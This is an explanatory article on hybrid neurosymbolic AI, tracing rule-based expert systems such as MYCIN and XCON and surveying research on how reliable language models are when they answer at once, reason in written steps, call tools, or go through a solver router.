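# Hybrid AI systems that join neural networks with symbolic components, and the reliability of one-step and multi-step answers

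## Neural networks, rule-based programs and how they are joined

A hybrid, or neurosymbolic, AI system joins a neural network, which learns from data, to a symbolic component, a program that applies explicit rules to symbols. The symbolic component can be a solver that determines whether a set of constraints can all hold together, a planner, an interpreter that runs program code, or a checker that verifies a mathematical proof line by line. The idea is decades old, but it has spread quickly since language models, the networks behind chatbots, became able to write code and formal logic.

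Engineers join neural networks with symbolic programs because the two have different weaknesses. A network can process ordinary language, photographs and speech, but its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones. A symbolic solver is exact, but someone must first state the problem in its formal language. *Neurosymbolic AI* (Szeider, 2026), a tutorial on solvers and language models, gives the example of a fair timetable, which anyone can describe in words but hardly anyone can express as constraints.

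### What a language model computes

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers called weights. The input is a list of numbers. The first layer multiplies these by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums, such as replacing every negative number with zero. Each later layer does the same with the results of the layer before it. During training, a program compares the network's output with the desired output over a huge number of examples, each time adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. Nobody decides what an individual weight represents, and usually nobody can tell after training.

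A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. The pieces are tokens: common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks, all from a fixed vocabulary. One run of the network from input to the next token is a forward pass. It goes through a fixed number of layers, so it has a limited number of computing steps in sequence, however hard the question is. At the end the network has a score z for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

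p(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The probabilities are all above zero and add up to one. An ordinary program around the model then picks a token, either the most likely one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. The program adds the token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, so a whole answer takes many forward passes. In Szeider's example, a user types a question about the capitals of France and Spain, and the model completes the text with "Paris. Madrid." The model keeps no memory between calls, so a chat program sends it the entire conversation again at every turn.

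A language model's probabilities are a different kind of output from a deduction. Suppose a prompt states that every parcel in the van goes to Leeds and that parcel 12 is in the van, and then asks where parcel 12 goes. A deduction combines the rule with the fact and can only yield Leeds. A language model might put 98% on "Leeds" and spread the rest over all the other tokens, including "London". Belle and Marcus (2026) argue in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* that because networks compute probability distributions over possible outcomes, they may predict outcomes that violate a constraint. People have to measure how often this happens on a given kind of task, because a distribution can still put nearly all its weight on the right answer every time.

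### A program made of rules

For much of the field's history, symbolic methods were the main road to AI, and their best-known commercial product was the expert system, a program that draws conclusions from if-then rules written down from human experts. MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University built in the 1970s, advised physicians on antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. Its builders, in *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, describe two main parts: a knowledge base, which holds the rules, and an inference engine, which applies them. Van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, prints rule 36, which in plain words runs:

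- IF the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard dye test), AND it has the shape of a rod, AND it is anaerobic,
- THEN conclude, with strength 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*.

The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true) that the builders based only loosely on probability. When a rule's conditions are themselves uncertain, the program takes the lowest of their certainty factors and lowers the conclusion's certainty accordingly. MYCIN grew to about 500 such rules.

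The engine chained the rules backwards. It started from a goal, such as the identity of an organism, and retrieved every rule whose conclusion was relevant to that goal. If a rule needed a fact that was still missing, finding that fact became a new goal, with its own rules. If no rule could supply the fact, the program printed a question for the physician.

The physician could type WHY instead of answering, and the program would display the rule it was working on. In van Melle's example, the program asks whether anyone had added penicillinase, an enzyme that breaks down penicillin, to a blood culture. The first WHY displays rule 39, which treats added penicillinase as weak evidence (0.4) that a gram-positive organism from blood is a contaminant. A second WHY displays rule 32, which treats an organism from a sterile source that is not a contaminant as strong evidence (0.9) of significant disease.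 A third displays rule 90, under which an organism associated with significant disease requires therapy. A physician who disagreed could point to the rule that was wrong, which is not possible with the weights of a neural network.

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues ran a blinded test on ten difficult cases of meningitis, picked by a physician unfamiliar with the program's methods. MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student all prescribed from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight outside specialists then rated the hundred prescriptions without knowing that one of the prescribers was a computer program.

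| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most raters (of 10) | Cases with a treatable pathogen left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five faculty specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

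MYCIN scored highest, but it beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of eighty, on ten cases, so it is fair to say that it performed on a par with specialists and a stretch to say that it performed better. Its score was only 65%, partly because the raters disagreed with one another. In one of the three cases where MYCIN did not win majority approval, it prescribed penicillin alone. Four raters had chosen the same treatment, but the other four wanted a second drug as well and rated MYCIN's prescription unacceptable.

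### Why expert systems stalled

MYCIN never went into production use, but other expert systems did. The first difficulty with them was getting the rules. Physicians were not used to analyzing their own reasoning, and according to *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, it was useless to ask them for everything they knew. The builders had to discuss difficult cases with them and pick out one usable fact at a time, which a programmer then turned into code.

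Someone then had to keep the rules current. The standard example is XCON, originally called R1, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University wrote for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Customers ordered VAX-11 computers from a long list of parts, and some orders lacked essential parts or combined parts that would not work together. XCON corrected the order and drew up the layout of the 90 or so components in a typical machine. McDermott's *The Formative Years* reports that DEC used it regularly from January 1980. According to Middlesex University's teaching page *Configuration with R1/XCon*, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, with an accuracy of 95–98% and savings of about $25 million a year.

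The program also kept growing. According to Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside DEC, it had about 750 rules on delivery. DEC gave the upkeep to engineers who mostly had no background in AI. They needed about a year and much help from the university before they could take over, and by then the program had about 1,000 rules. By 1984 it had 2,500. Polit judged that maintenance was probably the largest cost of such a system. In *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) counted 6,200 rules, of which about half, some 3,000, changed every year. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, and DEC designed a new rule language, RIME, mainly to make the successor easier to maintain.

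XCON was not unusual in this. In *Early Expert Systems*, Gill (1995) re-examined the first wave of commercial systems, after a market predicted to reach $4 billion had turned out to be roughly a tenth of that size. Using a 1987 catalogue and a telephone survey, Gill found that most of the systems had fallen into disuse by 1992, while about a third were thriving. Systems mostly fell into disuse because users did not accept them, developers left, the handover from development to maintenance went badly, or the company's priorities changed, rather than because of technical or economic failure. Bad answers therefore explain at most part of the decline of expert systems, although they are commonly blamed for it.

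But expert systems had a technical weakness that matters for later systems too. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called them brittle: they were hard to extend beyond what their designers had in mind, and usually couldn't detect when a case lay outside their limits. Told that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before. Given the name of a bacterium discovered after its rules were written, MYCIN printed "unrecognized response". McCarthy conceded that a physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea, so safe use depended on a reader who knew what the program lacked. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, similarly complained that programs of this kind represent their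 knowledge explicitly but often not its limits.

Rules were also no help with perception. MYCIN could use the fact that an organism was rod-shaped because a person had looked at a laboratory result and typed ROD. Writing rules that start from the raw image is much harder. Even a black-and-white picture of 16 by 16 pixels, an example from Belle and Marcus, has 2^256 possible states, a number with 78 digits. Neural networks learn the patterns from examples, which let them succeed at perception where rule-writers had failed.

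### Ways of joining the two

Most classifications of hybrid systems derive from one that the computer scientist Henry Kautz proposed in a 2020 lecture. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) counts five types in the lecture; the version that Kautz published in 2022 has six. His notation shows whether one part contains the other. In Symbolic[Neuro], a symbolic program calls a network, and in Neuro|Symbolic, a network passes its output to a symbolic stage. *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, by Mättas, Järv and Tammet, covers work up to mid-2026 and sorts systems more finely, into nine interface patterns (I0 to I8) based on what passes between the parts and what happens to it. It maps most of these patterns loosely onto Kautz's types. Five ways of joining the parts cover most of the systems that engineers build.

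- The network translates and a solver computes. A user asks for the shortest tour of Austria's nine provincial capitals, a language model writes this as constraints, and a solver returns a route of 1,564 km that it has proved optimal. (Neuro|Symbolic; I1)
- A checker accepts or rejects the network's proposals. In Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, a language model feeds a search for mathematical proofs, and the proof checker Lean verifies them. (Neuro|Symbolic or Neuro[Symbolic]; I3, or I5 where the checker verifies a formal property under stated assumptions)
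- Rules shape the training. A "semantic loss" adds a penalty to the training error when the network's predictions conflict with a logical formula. (Neuro:Symbolic→Neuro, or Neuro_{Symbolic} where a fixed schema limits what the network can predict; I2)
- A search program calls a network. A Go program such as AlphaGo searches through possible moves and uses networks to suggest moves and to estimate who is winning. (Symbolic[Neuro]; I6)
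- Rules block outputs or actions. A "shield" filters the actions of a trained controller while it runs and stops the ones that a safety rule forbids. (Neuro|Symbolic or Neuro[Symbolic]; I4)

Real systems mix these. Szeider's route planner also works as a loop, which Mättas and colleagues would code as I7. The solver's server checks each constraint as the model adds it and sends back the line and column of any error, and the model then tries again.

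The couplings differ considerably in what users can rely on. A solver or checker is valuable because of its soundness, the property that whatever it accepts follows from its premises. From "if A then B", "if B then C" and the fact A, a sound program may conclude C but not D. Soundness does not guarantee that A is true or that the checker will accept every correct answer. In the Austrian example, the proof of optimality covers the distances and constraints that the language model wrote down. If the model had miscopied a distance, the solver would have found the shortest route for the wrong set of distances. The server's inspection catches broken syntax and mismatched types, but it misses a well-formed constraint with the wrong meaning. The weak point is formalization, the translation of ordinary language into a formal one. MYCIN's cholera advice had the same defect, although the program had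 no neural network. The advice followed from the rules, but the rules left out what would kill the patient first.

Rules that act only during training make violations rarer, but nothing checks the outputs once training is over. Belle and Marcus note that a network's outputs may not conform to the knowledge that its designers put into the loss function. Even for systems with a checker, Mättas and colleagues treat every guarantee as limited to a stated property under stated assumptions, not as a general claim of safety.

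The outer boundary of the field is less settled. Kautz's remaining type, Symbolic-Neuro-Symbolic, covers any network that takes symbols in and gives symbols out, so a plain chatbot would qualify. The usual example is machine translation. Mättas and colleagues are stricter. They require an explicit symbolic representation with defined operations that constrain, check or otherwise take part in what the network learns or infers. Under this rule, neither tool calls nor chains of thought (the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer) are symbolic by default. A model that searches the web and summarises what it finds does not qualify, but one that writes a database query for an engine to execute does, because the query has a defined meaning and a program acts on it. No program can run or check a chain of thought in ordinary English as it stands, even if it looks like a proof.

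Belle and Marcus count language models with code interpreters, such as Python's, as neurosymbolic, but acknowledge in a footnote that it is debatable whether an interpreter counts in the same way as a solver. In practice, both compute exactly what they are given, even if it misstates the question. A solver also certifies that its result meets every constraint in a list, which is often easier for a person to read than code. Belle and Marcus take a firm side in the separate dispute over whether networks need any such components to reason reliably.

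### Zero-shot and single-shot

The word "shot" has two meanings in the study of language models. In "zero-shot prompting", a shot is a worked example, and the prompt contains none. In "single-shot answer", a shot is an attempt, and the model answers at once, without written steps or tools. Szeider uses "single-shot" for the lowest of five levels of use, where the model takes one input and gives one output. At the third level, the model decides when to call a tool.

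If a user asks a model what 17 times 24 is, gives no examples and requests only the number, the prompt is zero-shot and the answer is single-shot. If the user first shows three solved multiplications and still requests only the number, the prompt is no longer zero-shot, but the answer is still single-shot. If the user gives no examples and adds "Let's think step by step", the prompt is zero-shot and the answer takes several steps. The model may write that 17 times 20 is 340, that 17 times 4 is 68, and that the sum is 408.

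For reliability, the important difference is between giving only the final number and writing out the working first. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input to the next forward pass, so the partial products 340 and 68 are already in the input when the model has to add them. If the model gives only the answer, it must do all of the multiplication before writing the first digit. Multi-step prompting includes written working of this kind, as well as longer procedures in which a model makes several calls or reads tool results before answering. The label "zero-shot" in a table of test results does not show whether the testers allowed the model to write out steps. Many current models do so without being asked, so a short reply on the screen does not prove that the model answered in one step, even if the question was short.

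## Mathematics questions answered at once, in steps and with a program

Researchers usually compare immediate answers with step-by-step answers on school word problems, because each problem has one correct number and anyone can check the working. Most of the experiments below use GSM8K, a collection of grade-school problems with 1,319 test questions. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) give a typical problem in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Stephen's online grocery order comes to $40, the delivery vendor adds a 25% fee and $3 for delivery, and Stephen adds a $4 tip. The task is to work out how much he pays in total.

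A model that answers the problem at once gives only a number. The correct answer is 57, but 53 would look just as plausible, and a reader would have to solve the problem again to check it.

If the model writes a chain of thought, it can calculate that 25% of $40 is $10 and then add 40 + 10 + 3 + 4 to get 57. PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion weights, did this. The smaller PaLM 62B added the fee and the delivery charge correctly but left out the tip, and answered $53. Anyone who reads the working can easily spot the missing step.

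The model can also write a short program for an interpreter to run:

```
bill = 40
fee = 0.25 * bill
total = bill + fee + 3 + 4
print(total)
```

The interpreter prints 57.0. Its arithmetic is correct, but it would have printed 53.0 if the model had left out the tip. The wording of the problem is also slightly ambiguous. If the vendor charged the 25% on the delivery as well, the price would be $57.75, and the interpreter cannot determine which reading is right. A syntax error also makes the program fail, but the failure is visible, so the model can try again.

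### The experiments of 2022

Wei and colleagues showed models a few solved problems, usually eight, before the test problem. The examples in the standard prompt gave only the answers, while those in the chain-of-thought prompt also showed the working. In one test problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after seeing only answers in the examples, but when the examples included working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9.

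Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed the examples from the prompt and added the sentence "Let's think step by step". After the model wrote its reasoning, they sent the whole text back with a second prompt for the final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, kept the examples. Their method, self-consistency, sampled 40 chains of reasoning per question, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and took the most common final answer.

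Kojima and colleagues set the GSM8K scores side by side:

| Model and prompt | Immediate answer | One chain of thought | Majority of several chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B, eight examples | 17.9% | 56.9% | 74.4% |
| PaLM 540B, no examples | 12.5% | 43.0% | 70.1% |
| InstructGPT (text-davinci-002), eight examples | 15.6% | 48.7% | – |
| InstructGPT (text-davinci-002), no examples | 10.4% | 40.7% | – |

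Written steps more than tripled most of these scores, and voting added another 17 to 27 points. Voting helps when the wrong chains reach different answers. Suppose that 40% of a model's chains reach the right answer and the rest are spread over many wrong answers, none reached by more than 15% of chains. A single chain is wrong 60% of the time, but a vote among 40 chains is almost always right. If half of the chains share one misreading, the vote will usually pick the wrong answer. Voting also helps a weak model little. UL2, with 20 billion weights, solved 4.1% of GSM8K with one chain and 7.3% with 40.

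Wei and colleagues found that answering in steps improved scores only in models with around 100 billion weights or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse than when they answered at once. On problems that take a single operation, the steps added almost nothing to the score or lowered it.

Three control experiments narrowed down why writing out the steps helped. When the model wrote only an equation before its answer, GSM8K scores barely changed. When it wrote a row of dots as long as the equation, or put the working after the answer, it did about as well as with no working. So the steps helped only when they had content and came before the answer, which fits the idea that each written result serves as input for the next.

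One of the failed equations came from a problem in which Mike plays ping-pong for 40 minutes, scoring 4 points in the first half and 25% more in the second. LaMDA 137B, another Google model, wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6. It took a quarter of the 20 minutes instead of the 4 points, and then got the sum wrong. The equation actually equals 9, which is also the right answer to the problem. A calculator would have corrected the sum and hidden the confusion between minutes and points, so a correct number from a program is weak evidence that the program is correct.

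Wei and colleagues also read 50 of LaMDA's wrong solutions. In 46% of them, a small repair would have sufficed, such as correcting a calculation or adding one step. The other 54% showed a misunderstanding of the problem or incoherent reasoning. The researchers then ran all the equations in the models' chains through Python, which raised the scores on most tasks. This was already a small hybrid system, but it could correct only calculation errors.

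Gao and colleagues went further the same year with *Program-Aided Language Models* (PAL), in which the model writes the solution as a program and an interpreter runs it to produce the answer. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) lists PAL among several papers that got better results from models trained on code, such as OpenAI's Codex, by expressing the reasoning as code.

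In the first experiments, the measured benefit of steps could also depend on the wording of the baseline prompt. Kojima and colleagues saw no real benefit from steps on two sets of commonsense questions. But on one of them, StrategyQA, immediate answers scored 12.7% with one closing phrase and 54.3% with another ("The answer is"), while answers with steps stayed between 52% and 55%. Steps therefore appeared to add 42 points or lose 2, depending on the phrase.

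### Requested and forced answers

The gain from answering in steps is the difference between a model's scores with and without them, so an unreliable score without steps makes the gain unreliable too. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 published comparisons and found that in 16, nothing stopped the model from reasoning in writing before its supposedly direct answer. They then measured how much this affects the results.

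Each model answered each question under three conditions:

- With chain of thought, the prompt told it to think step by step.
- For a *requested* answer, the prompt told it to give only the final answer, without any working.
- For a *forced* answer, the researchers wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply themselves and cut it off after at most 16 more tokens, which is a few words.

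The main panel had 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download, each with up to 35 billion weights. The researchers repeated the experiment on six larger open models and on Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's commercial flagship, with its reasoning mode switched off. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language tasks). The researchers held back a fourth set, HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, to test their findings at the end. They ran every condition with 24 versions of the prompt to keep the wording of any one version from skewing the results.

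The models often did not answer at once when asked to. On average, 43% of their replies to this request ran past 16 tokens on both GSM8K and MATH-500, and 32% did on BIG-Bench Hard. Individual models ranged from 0% to 100% on GSM8K. These percentages somewhat overstate how often the models reasoned, because some long replies only restated the question. A language model that judged a sample of 2,525 replies found a real reasoning step in 63% of the long ones on GSM8K and 68% on MATH-500, and in at most 1% of the short ones. It agreed with two human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

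Stricter wording reduced long answers but did not eliminate them. The models still answered at length a third of the time when they were told "Give only the final answer. Do not show any working under any circumstances." With no instruction about working, every reply on GSM8K was long. Forced accuracy varied little across six versions of the request, from 22.8% to 25.1%.

The long replies were also the better ones. On MATH-500 questions where a model gave a long requested answer, it was right 38.0% of the time, against 17.7% when forced and 46.9% with a chain of thought. Short requested answers scored close to forced ones. This suggests a simple correction. If w is the share of long requested answers, then

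gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced answers

The effect was large for Qwen4-Max, the most accurate of the 36 models on the mathematics questions. On 398 MATH-500 questions, 79% of its requested answers were long. Its accuracy with chain of thought was 2.7 points higher than with requested answers and 16.0 points higher than with forced ones. The formula predicts a gain over requested answers of (1 − 0.79) × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, so nearly all of the difference between the two gains comes from replies in which the model did not answer directly.

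On a sample of 100 GSM8K questions, Qwen4-Max got 90.2% right when forced to answer at once and 96.3% with steps. PaLM 540B got 17.9% right at once in 2022, so the strongest models' immediate answers to school problems have become much more reliable. The smaller open models have not improved as much at answering immediately. The median score of the 29 smaller models was 25.9% at once and 91.9% with steps.

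Because some models reason without being asked much more than others, the choice of baseline also changes which models seem to benefit most from steps. Ariel and colleagues compared how much the models in every pair gained from steps. Switching the baseline from requested to forced answers reversed the order in 20% and 21% of pairs on the two mathematics sets and in 18% on BIG-Bench Hard. Among the larger models, for example, Qwen3.5-122B gained 47.0 points over its requested answers on MATH-500 and Mistral Large 3 gained 40.9, but over their forced answers they gained 37.4 and 46.5. Prompt variation does not explain most of these reversals, because two prompt versions under the same baseline ordered 92% to 96% of pairs the same way.

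Several earlier claims about who benefits from steps now look less firm:

- Kojima and colleagues had reported that larger models gain more. Ariel and colleagues tried this on eight series of models that differ only in size. On MATH-500 it held in seven of the eight against requested answers, but in only four against forced ones. On BIG-Bench Hard it held in six and eight.
- Wei and colleagues had reported that steps hurt small models. In the new data, the smallest model of a series lost accuracy in at most three of eight series, whichever the benchmark and baseline.
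- Meincke and colleagues, in a 2025 report from the Wharton School subtitled *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, had concluded that steps help mostly older or smaller models that do not reason unprompted. Their direct answers were requested ones, or replies to the bare question. Strong models often reason in both cases, which makes their gain look small.

On MATH-500, each extra point of forced accuracy went with about one more point of gain from steps, but only 0.03 points when the gain was measured against requested answers. The requested baseline therefore hides an advantage of the stronger models, and it can even reverse the apparent effect of other techniques. On GSM8K, five solved examples with bare answers lowered requested accuracy by 5.7 points but raised forced accuracy by 2.9, probably because the examples led the models to stop writing out their working. The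 share of long replies fell from 44% to 4%.

Forcing an answer by starting the model's reply for it is also an imperfect measure of single-shot ability, because it can change the answer for reasons other than preventing written working. Qwen3.5-122B almost never wrote any working when asked for a bare answer, yet it scored 56% on MATH-500 when forced and 46% when asked. The forced score is more relevant to claims about what a model can do without steps, but a company that will simply ask its model for a short answer should measure it that way. Single-shot ability is also getting harder to study, because the current flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off.

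### Where steps add little or do harm

On HotpotQA, writing out steps brought almost no gain, so the choice of baseline hardly mattered. Compared with forced answers, the median change across the panel was a gain of 0.7 points and the mean change was a loss of 1.3. There may be little to work out in steps, because the prompt already contains the passages with the facts and the answer is usually a name.

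This agrees with a broader comparison from 2024, *To CoT or not to CoT?* by Sprague and colleagues. *Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) summarises that comparison as finding gains from chain of thought mainly on mathematical and symbolic tasks, with little or no gain on most other benchmarks. Unlike the claims about model size, this pattern held when the baseline changed. Within BIG-Bench Hard, Ariel and colleagues found that symbolic tasks gained 14.5 points more than language tasks when the baseline was requested answers, and 18.2 points more when it was forced answers.

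The Wharton report adds that asking for steps has almost no effect on dedicated reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of steps before they answer. The request is redundant because these models write the steps anyway, so the finding doesn't show that the steps themselves are useless.

Reasoning models overthink when they keep reasoning after they could have answered correctly. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, measured this in six open reasoning models. They cut each chain of reasoning at many points, had the model answer 16 times from each point, and looked for the earliest point with the highest accuracy. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after that point, and accuracy was 9.0 points lower by the end of the chain.

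A larger share of tokens after the peak did not mean a larger drop in score. On MATH-500, 79% of the tokens came after the peak, but the score fell by only 1.8 points, so the extra reasoning was mostly wasted. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, 61% came after the peak and the score fell by 17 points. These losses are partly due to hindsight, because the researchers picked the best point of each chain after seeing all the scores, and with 16 answers per point some peaks will be lucky. A model that has to decide when to stop while it is writing could not avoid the whole loss. The 64% figure is more useful as a sign of how much computation goes into text that does not improve the answer.

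Longer reasoning may do more harm when no calculation can settle the question. Bogdan gave seven models 45 questions at five reasoning lengths, from none to unlimited. Some of the questions had no settled answer. A typical dilemma of this kind is which of two patients with identical clinical profiles should get the last ventilator. On such questions, longer reasoning lowered scores by an estimated 17.3 points (95% interval 7.7 to 25.5), while matched questions with definite answers showed no such drop. The effect was clear in the mid-sized models, weaker in the two frontier models and absent or reversed in the two weakest. It also depends on how one scores answers to questions that have no agreed answer, so it is weaker evidence than a drop in arithmetic scores would be.

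Sometimes more reasoning lowers a model's score simply because the model runs out of tokens. On *The Endless Exam*, a test in which models construct mathematical objects, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.9 at medium reasoning effort and 43.7 at high effort (Zhang, 2026). At high effort, 32 of its 69 replies used up the limit of 128,000 tokens.

### Altered questions and a calculator that lowers the score

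GSM8K has been public since 2021, so its questions, or close copies, may be in models' training data. The best-known check on this is GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh et al., 2024), which uses templates to give GSM8K problems new names and numbers. One version also adds a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. Most models of the time were less accurate on these variants.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, ran a related test on somewhat newer models. They kept each original problem and added background, paraphrases, hedging words such as "reportedly", or facts about similar people and things. The facts about similar people and things lowered chain-of-thought scores the most. GPT-4.1-mini fell from 93.2% to 89.2%, Qwen3-32B from 94.0% to 89.4%, and the small Qwen3-4B from 91.0% to 81.4%. These models did not depend on the benchmark's exact wording, but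 the test does not rule out memorised problems, because the original numbers stayed in place.

The same experiment gave the models a calculator, and their scores fell. For GPT-4.1-mini, averaged over the original and altered questions, the researchers took the change apart by adding one element at a time:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written steps, no tool | 90.7% |
| The format of tool calls, but no tool | 86.8% |
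| Tool calls that return nothing useful | 48.8% |
| A working calculator | 76.6% |
| A tool that returns the correct final answer | 82.2% |

Zhang and colleagues call the loss a "tool-use tax", arguing that the procedure of calling a tool causes more errors than the calculator prevents. Separating these two effects is a little artificial, since a calculator that returns nothing useful will mislead a model in ways that a working one would not. But the overall loss of 14 points does not depend on that separation. The distractors did not cause the loss either, although the paper presents it as a problem of noisy input. On the original questions, using the calculator lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score even more, by nearly 18 points.

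The last row of the table shows that even when the tool returned the right answer, GPT-4.1-mini did worse than it had with no tool. The two Qwen models scored slightly higher with this help than they had without tools. Of GPT-4.1-mini's 585 wrong answers with the working calculator, about 70% were to questions that it had solved by writing out the steps. The calculator could help little on these problems because the model could already do the sums, and using it required new decisions about when to call the tool, what to enter, when to stop and how to use the result. On HotpotQA, where the same model also had search and reading tools, its score fell by only 0.6 points.

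### Choosing the solver in advance

A separate program can make these decisions instead of the model. *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen, 2026) describes a router that inspects each question before any language model runs. It sends arithmetic to an exact evaluator, equations to an algebra program, and questions about stated facts and rules to a logic engine. Only word problems go to the language model, Phi-4-mini, which is small enough to run on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer.

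The router sorts questions by their form. It first replaces each word or sign with one of 12 classes, so that "calculate 4 + 3" becomes command, number, operator, number. It then runs the sequence through small automata, one per category. Each automaton follows a fixed table to move from one state to the next as it reads each symbol, and accepts or rejects the sequence at the end. The learning algorithm L* built the automata by proposing sequences, having the language model or a simple rule classify them, and checking the result against 40 labelled questions. Sorting a new question takes less than 0.05 milliseconds.

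The researchers tested the system on 100 other questions, 25 of each type. They compared it with Program-of-Thought, in which the same language model writes a Python program for every question, and with a tool-calling agent, in which the model itself chooses one of the router's exact solvers.

| System | Arithmetic | Algebra | Logic | Word problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router, up to 512 tokens for word problems | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 98.3% |
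| Router, up to 30 tokens | 100% | 100% | 100% | 12% | 78.0% |
| Program-of-Thought | 96% | 88% | 16% | 88% | 72.0% |
| Tool-calling agent | 95% | 76% | 59% | 5% | 58.7% |
| Language model alone, up to 30 tokens | 48% | 40% | 53% | 8% | 37.3% |

The headline comparison, 98.3% against 58.7%, overstates the effect of routing. Half of the gap comes from the longer token limit, which let the model write out its steps on word problems; with a limit of 30 tokens, the router scored 78.0%. A comparison without the word problems is fairer. On the three structured types, the router was right every time, the agent about 77% of the time and Program-of-Thought about 67%.

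The agent had the same solvers, so its errors on those three types came from using them badly. On logic questions it often didn't call the engine, and on algebra it often wrote a malformed call. Program-of-Thought did well wherever the solution was a calculation, but Phi-4-mini could rarely turn rules in English into correct Python.

The routing task was easy, though, because each type of question came from a different dataset with its own recognisable style. A set of hand-written patterns also sorted all 100 questions correctly. Real questions mix styles. *SymbolLKG* (2026) describes a harder case, in which a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, chose between several logic solvers. It chose correctly for 86% of 500 questions, but for only 53% of those from one dataset, ProntoQA. On that dataset, it confused a solver that allows only "true" or "false" with one that also allows "unknown". The two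 kinds of question have similar wording but different logic. If nobody has stated that Felix is green, the first solver returns "false" and the second returns "unknown".

Routing also does not correct misread questions. An earlier version of the router, with hand-written patterns, got only one of the 100 questions wrong. In that question, Allan has 40 cannoli and twice as much corn, then buys 60 more cannoli and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". The reference answer is 200, which is correct if he buys 40 fewer corns than the 60 new cannoli, or 20. Phi-4-mini subtracted 40 from all 100 cannoli, which gave 60 new corns and a total of 240. A second model, Qwen2.5-Math, did the same. Both models' arithmetic was right, so neither a calculator nor a vote between the two would have changed the answer. The question is badly written, and 240 is a reasonable answer to it.

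### Frontier models with and without tools

Phi-4-mini and GPT-4.1-mini are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Stronger models gain much more from tools, at least on problems they cannot solve by writing alone. Zhang's Endless Exam has 69 problems of this kind. One is to build the largest possible network of points in which each point has at most four neighbours and any two are at most five links apart. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra found a network of 203 points, while the best published one has 364. A program checks every construction and compares its size or quality with a reference. A score of 100 means that a model matches the references on average.

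| Model, at high effort | Score without tools | Score with code and web access | Quality relative to published records, without and with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.9 | 143.2 | 0.76 → 0.998 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8 | 180.1 | 0.57 → 0.985 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 34.9 | 119.4 | 0.25 → 0.961 |

All three models improved greatly with tools. Astra was best without tools, but Opus 5.5 was best with them, and Luna with tools scored higher than Astra without. Ranking models by their written answers is therefore a poor guide to how well they will perform with an interpreter.

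The table cannot show how much of the gain came from running code. With tools, the models could also search the web, where the record constructions for 30 of the problems are published. All three came very close to those records but beat none. They also had two hours per problem and no token limit, whereas without tools they were limited to 128,000 tokens. The other 39 problems provide better evidence of the effect of computation, since the reference for these was the output of Zhang's own baseline algorithms. On these problems, Astra improved from 1.04 times the reference without tools to 1.76 times with them. Opus 5.5 reached 2.43 times with tools, but with a wide margin of error (1.52 to 4.10).

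The program around the model also affects results when tools are available from the start. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 19% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems from the research group Epoch AI, in Epoch's standard harness. This harness is the program that runs the model's tools, including a Python interpreter, and selects what the model receives next. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a larger system around the same model that tries several approaches in parallel and requires reviews of the work. This system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%) in a blind test that Epoch ran. Unlike the standard harness, it had no limit on model calls or tokens, so some of the improvement may come from extra computation and some from better organisation of the work.

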